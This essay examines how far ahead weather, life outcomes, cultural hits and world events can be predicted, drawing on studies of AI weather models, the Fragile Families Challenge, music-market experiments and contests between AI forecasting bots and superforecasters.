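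One of these more precise runs began on 24 December 2015. Its forecast for fifteen days later was slightly mild weather over northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. Temperatures were actually more than 5°C below normal in most of northern Europe and close to normal in most of the United States.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple equation fits the growth of the differences well. If ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, then

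dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The term αε is ordinary chaotic growth, in proportion to the error already present. The constant β stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales, such as those of clouds, even if the starting error is zero. While ε is small, the factor (1 − ε) hardly matters, and an error of ε₀ grows to a tolerable error of Δ in a time of roughly

T ≈ (1/α) ln[(αΔ + β)/(αε₀ + β)]

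If β were zero, this would be the logarithmic formula for ordinary chaos, and T could grow without limit as the starting error ε₀ shrank. When β is above zero, T stops growing once αε₀ is much smaller than β. Under this equation, reducing the starting error far beyond the tenfold gain, to one part in ten billion, would add perhaps hours or even minutes to T.

The first reductions in a forecast's starting errors extend its range the most. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's errors by 20% would gain about one day, and cutting them by half about two. In the simulations, a tenfold cut gained three to five days, less than the 6.6 days it would gain if every halving added two. When the team wrote, useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days three decades earlier. Weather features under 200 km across can be predicted less than three days ahead, and those under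 400 km less than five.

Six starting dates in two seasons are a small sample, and the answer could change with a better model. The team was able to do only one pair of runs on a finer American model with a 3 km grid, where errors grew at a similar rate. They expect more detailed models to shorten the horizon, if anything. Other estimates differ by a few days in either direction. Selz and Craig found a horizon of 12–13 days with a physics-based German model and a stricter definition of failure, and Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

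These figures support the first premise of the sceptical argument, at least for the weather on a particular day. Someone with far better instruments and a perfect model could still forecast perhaps 50% further ahead than meteorologists could in 2019.

### What AI models learned from past weather

Traditional forecasts come from computers that solve the equations of physics. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next starting point. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

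Experts, including Lorenz, had long doubted that weather could be forecast from past records. One estimate put the amount of past weather a forecaster would need at 10³⁰ years. It assumed the forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and look up what happened next. Neural networks can instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to storms in another. The supposed limit applied to searching for a matching day, and researchers avoided it by finding a better method.

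In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) found evidence that AI models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and raised the possibility that the models solve physical equations of their own. If they do, those equations would be a good example of the diffuse regularities that Smith calls cloud laws.

### Starting states tuned in hindsight

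Vonich and Hakim used an AI model to challenge the two-week horizon itself. They asked whether GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, could forecast much further ahead if it started from a slightly different description of the weather. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take the standard reconstruction of the weather at a given time in 2020 and let GraphCast forecast the next two days.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did.
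3. Calculate how the error would respond to a change in each number in the starting state, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and start again, until it covers 14 days or, in some cases, 32.

The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such reconstructions, so the tuned states were plausible descriptions of the weather. Tuning reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for each of the 732 starting times. In the 61 cases with the longer tuning, the forecasts stayed useful by the conventional standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33 days.

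This procedure can't produce an ordinary forecast, because step 2 requires the weather of the following weeks. On the first day, many slightly different starting states fit the observations equally well. The procedure selects the one that leads to the weather that occurred, which nobody can do in advance. Similarly, someone could film a pinball for 50 bounces and then search a simulator for the launch that reproduces them, but still be unable to predict the next ball's path.

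Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting states in real time, and their results suggest that doing so would be hard. The corrections for temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two, so Monday's correction is a poor guide to Thursday's. Adding the average correction to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%.

The forecasts tuned to match the weather through day 14 stayed better than the originals until nearly day 30. Tuning had brought them close to the true weather on day 14, so their later success resembles that of a fresh forecast started that day more than that of a forecast made a month ahead.

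The tuning also compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They acknowledge that the corrections mix real improvements in the description of the weather with fixes specific to GraphCast, and that they can't fully separate the two.

Still, the experiment gives some reason to question the conventional view that errors from clouds wipe out all predictability within two weeks. If that view is right, it is odd that any starting state should lead GraphCast to follow the real atmosphere for a month. The tuning could not simply have stored the month's weather in the starting state, which contains less than 2% as many numbers (although the month contains less independent information than its size suggests, because the weather at one moment strongly resembles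 that of six hours earlier). Vonich and Hakim think that errors at small scales may have only a weak effect on large ones. The main alternative explanation is that GraphCast is more predictable than the real atmosphere.

### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested that alternative on six AI models. They started each model several times from the weather of 26 June 2021, with differences between the starts a thousand times smaller than the usual uncertainty, and compared the results with those of the physics-based German model. In the physics-based model, the tiny differences grew explosively in areas of heavy rain and then spread to larger scales. None of the six AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way.

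Pangu-Weather and the larger model Aurora behaved like Lorenz's 1963 system, in which ever better measurements could extend the forecast without limit. GraphCast had a horizon of about 15 to 17 days, but numerical noise in the computation caused it. When Selz and Craig ran two other models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, the rapid growth of errors disappeared. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four more recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and also concluded that future models need better physical constraints.

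Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They demonstrated this in a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on different parts of the data. Networks trained on all the data reproduced something like the butterfly effect. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce it but forecast those variables with about one seventh of the error.

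Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps show a similar trade-off. The version that advances the forecast 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grow more like those in a physics-based model, but forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may come from running a network 24 times as often, which adds more of the network's own errors to the forecast.

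Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the AI models learn the average effect of clouds on large weather patterns without tracking the clouds themselves, so errors about individual clouds cannot grow. This helps the forecast, but it also makes the models a poor guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. To show how much a model can differ from the atmosphere, the team trained one to run backwards. It reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, whereas a physics-based calculation run backwards fails quickly because it has to undo friction and mixing.

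Slow error growth in an AI model is weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. Accurately forecasting a particular day's weather three weeks ahead, without hindsight, would be much stronger evidence. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the best AI forecasts from ordinary starting states were useful for a little over nine days, well within the traditional limit.

### Hurricanes

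Within the horizon, AI has made forecasts much better, most clearly for hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, reports that the company's WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning, so a three-day forecast can be about as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be. Zhang and colleagues calculated that official American forecasts of storm tracks had been gaining almost a day of lead time per decade, so the extra day is equivalent to roughly ten years of progress at that rate.

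DeepMind's model has also performed well in actual hurricane seasons. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, used data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, to compare forecasts up to early September 2026. The model predicted storm tracks better than every other public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the center's official track forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength. It had beaten the official track forecasts the previous season too.

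The center's forecasters began using the model in their official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). They still predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model did alone, which does not fit very well with Chollet's argument that people can get most of a machine's advantages from external tools.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October 2026. According to Meszaros, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. A single storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the record of two seasons. AI models may be less reliable for storms unlike any in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which such models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes.

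All these gains are in the first few days of a forecast, where much of the error evidently came from incomplete knowledge rather than inherent unpredictability. Forecasts by the Hurricane Center's human experts were far from the best possible.

### What stays predictable

Some features of the weather remain predictable after the details no longer are. Forecasters run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and study the runs together as an ensemble. Averaging the runs cancels some of their random errors. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which ensemble forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days, and Zhang and colleagues accept that large, slow patterns can be predictable for longer than two weeks.

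Seasonal averages can be predictable months ahead because they depend partly on things that change slowly. An unusually warm tropical Pacific, for example, shifts the odds of rain and drought over several continents for a whole season. Climate, the average of weather over decades, depends mainly on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air. Anyone can forecast that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next March. Averages are also predictable in Lorenz's three equations, where the long-run average of z is the same from almost any starting point.

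Forecasting a predictable average still requires a model that includes the right causes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' statistics. But they also cite simplified models that lacked some variables and responded wrongly when outside conditions changed, which is a serious weakness for forecasting a warming climate.

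Ensembles also help people make decisions that can't wait for certainty. If 15 of 50 runs produce a flood, the forecaster can put its probability at about 30%. If sending supplies in advance costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm in a flood, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%. Palmer describes how relief agencies now choose such thresholds beforehand and send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster instead of after it, as they once did.

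An extra day of warning can be very valuable even if the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that better forecasts of hurricane tracks may already have saved billions of dollars. Mistaken warnings can be deadly. In 2005, about a month after Hurricane Katrina, Hurricane Rita threatened Houston but came ashore far to the east. CIRA's *AI Hurricane Forecasting, a new hammer in the toolbox* recounts that more than 100 people died because of the evacuation and its aftermath. Many died of heat exhaustion, and 23 nursing home residents died in a bus fire.

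## Life outcomes and hit songs

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead weather is predictable because they have good equations for the atmosphere. Nobody has such equations for a person's life or a crowd's taste, so researchers mostly have to judge how predictable these are by how well the best forecasts do. Forecasts may do poorly because the outcome depended on chance, because the data lacked something important, or because the model was too weak to make full use of the data. Of these, only chance would still limit the forecasts of a superintelligence that could collect any data it wanted.

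### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran in 2017 and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The 160 teams of researchers received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from interviews and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction, material hardship and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

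The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only 10% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone.

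A regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams chose very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

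A model with a low R² can still be useful when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring such predictions, notes that eviction had affected 6% of families in the training data. Suppose a model correctly separates the fifth of families with a 17% risk of eviction from the rest, whose risk is just over 3%. Its R² would be about 0.05, roughly the best that any team achieved for eviction. But a charity that could afford to help one family in five could use the model to reach more than half of those about to be evicted.

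The organisers might have chosen six unusually difficult outcomes by chance. *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median improvement over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62), but income and height at 15 depend heavily on their values at nine. A model that used only a child's sex and height for their age at nine predicted height as well as the elaborate models did.

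### Irreducible error and learning error

The sociologist Sara McLanahan, who worked on both the original study and the Challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, made the question more precise by splitting the expected squared error in two:

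E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X stands for everything the researchers recorded about a child, Y for the child's later grades and f(X) for the model's prediction. A thousand children with identical records will still get different grades, and the first term, the *irreducible error*, measures how much those grades vary. No model can reduce it, because a model has to make the same prediction for identical records. The best prediction is the group's average. The second term, the *learning error*, measures how far the model's prediction is from that average.

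To find out what caused the errors, the team interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the Challenge's best model predicted. Some children's lives had changed after the last survey at age nine. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15.

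Other errors came from gaps in the survey. Nobody had asked about the elderly neighbour who got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had answered that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

Explanations given afterwards need some caution, since almost any result can be made to look inevitable. A parent's death, for example, can seem to explain why a child did not finish school, though many children lose a parent and still finish. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, but the families knew how things had turned out.

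Surveying more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, while asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error but give the model more to learn. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families. A superintelligence might need fewer families if it already understood a great deal about how children develop. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts know this much, and are unsure whether experts ever will.

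Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling the first term irreducible, because its size, like the uncertainty of a coin toss, depends entirely on what information the forecaster has. The Challenge therefore measured how well people could predict from one survey, which doesn't establish a limit for every possible intelligence.

### Newer models and larger datasets

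*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023), a widely discussed study, seems much more encouraging. It describes life2vec, a neural network that treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a pay rise, a heart attack or a move to the countryside, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Savcisens and colleagues trained it on official records covering about six million Danes and used it to predict when people would die and aspects of their personality. This does not contradict the Challenge's results, because death is much easier to predict from age and illness than a teenager's grades are from anything recorded by the age of nine.

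*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used official registers covering nearly six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked had one. The best survey model identified 66%, and about 91% of its picks were correct. Both winners used an established method that combines many decision trees. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model each did slightly worse than the winner on the register data.

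Much of the survey's success came from asking people whether they intended to have children. A regression that used only their answers did at least as well as 62% of the models submitted for the survey. When the organisers tested the winning survey and register models on the same people, the register model was less accurate, even though it had been trained on data from about four million people. Its performance barely improved beyond the first 100,000.

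Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated couples who knew whether they wanted a child and never changed their minds, and randomly varied how quickly they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model with perfect information about the couples' plans would still have missed between 1% and 17% of the people who had a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best model using real survey data missed 34%, so this kind of chance explains at most about half of its misses. The simulation leaves out other kinds of chance, such as when people meet a partner or lose a job.

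The Dutch contest took place in 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a history, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the best older method. It predicted the person's age at that event correctly 35% of the time, compared with 15%. Some events were easy to predict, since military service that has started must end. The researchers had also assigned retirement at 67 to everyone without a record of retiring earlier, a pattern any model could learn. Even so, the improvement in timing is large.

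Language models can also use evidence that surveys leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which may tell a good reader much that questionnaires don't cover. Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest kinds of model on the American families, and consider it an open question how well those models would do.

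### Running history eight times

Nobody can go back and see whether Bella would have done well had chance gone differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to doing this for songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

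The team ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. In both, seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made the results differ more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

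The experiment shows that knowing the songs and the general audience is not enough to predict the hits, and in practice no record company will know much more than that. Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This goes slightly too far, because each world had different visitors, who arrived in a different order. An observer who knew every visitor's taste and the order of arrival might have predicted the hits in each world. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who talk to each other.

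### How far a post will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for the same limit in a real market for attention. They define skill as everything stable about a product and its maker that contributes to success, and luck as the rest. If S is success and Q is skill, the highest possible R² for a forecaster who knows Q perfectly is

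R²max = 1 − E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

The numerator is Lundberg and colleagues' irreducible error, with perfect knowledge of skill in place of survey answers.

The team took 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular websites and tried to predict how many times other users would repost each one, using only information available before the post appeared. Models that used only the content scored below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised the score to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of reposts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. That average alone did almost as well as all the other information combined, which the team took as a sign that much of the remaining variation was luck.

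"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" simulated eight billion cascades (chains of reposts) on an artificial network of seven million users to estimate how accurately a post's spread could be predicted. If all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew this and knew who had posted could reach an R² of 0.93. Letting contagiousness vary by 15% between posts cut this to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post, probably because the more contagious posts spread much further in some runs than in others. Small mistakes in judging how contagious a post is also lowered the best achievable R².

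These ceilings apply to a forecaster who knows the post and its author but not what each follower will do. Each repost in the simulation is a random draw, which builds in the assumption that nobody can know more. R² is also sensitive to outliers, and because fewer than 3% of posts get ten reposts, a few enormous cascades can dominate the score.

Forecasters do much better if they can see early results. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) predicts, with strong results, how much further cascades will grow once they have reached a certain size. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and set it aside, because knowing that a song is already popular doesn't help anyone write a popular song. But a record company can use this information by releasing many songs, watching them for a week and then spending its advertising budget on the ones that take off.

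### Influencing the early count

An agent might also create the early popularity itself. A model called Pólya's urn shows how much this could matter. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for downloads of two songs. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so nobody can usefully predict it at the start. If a cheat adds eight red balls before the first draw, the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 90%. If the cheat waits until the urn contains 500 balls of each colour, the same eight balls raise it only to 50.4%. In this model, the final share is hard to predict because it depends heavily on the first few draws, and a cheat who acts early can change it greatly for the same reason.

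Real listeners also care about the music, which limits that power. Salganik and Watts measured the limit in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by inverting the popularity ranking in a similar music market, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking did not last. The manipulation also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

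*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Some people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, which makes it look more popular and encourages others to choose it, until it takes the lead. A manipulator therefore has the most influence when songs are similar in quality, which is also when forecasters do worst. The experimenters controlled the whole website, but a manipulator in a real market may find even this influence hard to get, because they have to get past the company that runs the ranking and compete with other manipulators.

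People who make decisions about individual lives can also achieve a lot with limited foresight. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing American judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40% without increasing crime. They advise decision makers to pay less attention to a prediction's accuracy and more to whether using it improves results. Sometimes a person can fix a problem without having predicted it. Neither the model nor his family predicted Charles's bad term, but his mother became concerned and banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

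## Forecasting world events: AI against the best humans

People who forecast elections or wars can use any evidence they find, unlike the researchers who tried to predict teenagers' grades from a single survey. They can also compare their records with other people's. Forecasting contests have identified a few people, often called superforecasters, who predict unusually well, and AI systems now compete with them on the same questions.

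These contests test a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They argue that machines beat people at chess because chess rewards high-speed calculation, which few real-world tasks require. They expect much of the error in forecasting to be irreducible because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and they think trained people are already near the limit of accuracy.

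The word "meaningfully" leaves some room for argument. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) If an AI won only because it was better calibrated, they could say the prediction still held.

### The Brier score and its floor

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

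(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance of q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The right-hand side splits the error in the same way as Lundberg and colleagues' formula for life outcomes. The first term is the irreducible error, and the second depends on how far the forecast is from the true chance. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the best possible forecast has an average error of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an average error of 0.22, so being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

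Such a small difference is hard to detect. The forecaster who said 70% beats the one who said 60% by 0.07 when the event happens and loses by 0.13 when it doesn't. With this much scatter, it would take about 340 such questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

As with the coin toss, the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information would divide a large group of 70% events into two equal halves, one at 95% and the other at 45%. The lowest possible average score would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. Nobody can calculate the floor from results alone, because outcomes don't reveal the true chances. But if one forecaster scores lower than the others on the same questions, over enough of them to rule out luck, then the others were still above the floor.

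### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared people with bots since 2024. A bot is a program that uses one or more language models to search for news, reason about a question and give a probability. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the comparison as follows:

1. It gave 297 questions to 173 bots. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.
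2. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see their answers.
3. The ten bots that did best on the remaining questions formed a team.
4. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams.

Metaculus scores this comparison with logarithms instead of squared errors. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to the outcome that happened and the professionals gave it 50%.

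| Round | Bot team's score | Professionals ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the bots were losing badly. A year later, in spring 2026, the gap was equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 49.4% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in 93.5% of such rounds.

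The six results don't show a steady enough trend to extrapolate with confidence. The first four show no clear improvement, and the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance. Geopolitics was also only one of many subjects, alongside business, sport, law and cryptocurrencies, so the scores are only an approximate test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

The best individual people still beat the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Metaculus trusts these rankings less than the team results, because when many individuals are compared, some are more likely to be misranked by luck. The individual and team results are compatible, because bots gain a lot from pooling their forecasts. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, much worse than the team of ten bots. As with weather ensembles,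 averaging the forecasts cancels some of their errors. Pooling works only with good bots, though. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus entered a much simpler bot, a general-purpose Claude model with a news search, which came 33rd. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, that put it in the lower half of the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

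At the start of July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. A bot then won the Cup, the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Luck has a large effect on rankings based on only fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares the Cups to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has an interest in its success. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

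De Neufville also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The humans in these contests may therefore have had a good deal of help from AI, so a tie is harder to interpret as a measure of unaided human ability.

### ForecastBench and the market price

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs continuously. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from betting and forecasting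 websites, which no AI had done before.

The evidence that AI systems equal superforecasters is fairly weak. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system but about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected for those systems. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, which means the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

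Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raised two more objections in *Not So Fast*. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered largely from databases. The systems might also be copying the market price, which ForecastBench shows entrants for each market question. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

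*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much the entrants add to the market price. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate, once Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck.

The test compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. Dominus describes the result as failing to beat the price shown, but an entrant could improve on that price and still count as worse than the market. When Dominus compared the published scores with the older price, about a quarter of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did better than they would have by copying it, although some may have been lucky.

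Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the most likely exceptions. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis, so judging them without the correction for 527 tests is reasonable. Their p-values are then 0.004 and 0.017. On the 57 resolved market questions from their 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that advantage is real, the market price is not the limit on forecasting accuracy.

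Weaker systems get most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without it. They score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would score higher, at 70.9.

### How much can markets add?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, expects them to become only slightly better than people. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (Reeves, 2026), he argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. In a game between two top teams, a forecaster can gain a little accuracy by allowing for home advantage, and a tiny bit more by studying the players, but the result remains close to a coin toss.

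Reeves relies on *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he wrote with Goel and others. It compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with polls and simple statistical models across thousands of sports and film events. The Las Vegas betting market for professional American football was only 3% more accurate than a model that used little more than home advantage and each team's win-loss record. In baseball the market was no better than the model. Bettors have strong reasons to study injuries, tactics and everything else that might matter, so a 3% gain suggests that very little of the remaining uncertainty could be removed.

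The writer Scott Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he first points out that the 3% is less trivial than it sounds. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points. The market reduced it by another 0.4, so everything else the bettors knew helped half as much as the teams' records. For films, the market beat a model that already used how many screens would show the film and how many people were searching for it online, which is enough to distinguish an obscure independent film from a Disney blockbuster.

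Alexander also objects that sports are designed to be unpredictable, since people wouldn't watch a sport if the winner were obvious in advance. Leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, and the rules give both sides the same number of players on a symmetrical field.

Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the football comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing team, 37% of the data. The gap remained small, with an error of 13.0 points for the market and 13.5 for the simple model. It was also small in baseball, which has no strict salary cap. Evenly matched teams therefore don't fully explain why markets add so little, but even a lopsided game is much less certain than many political questions.

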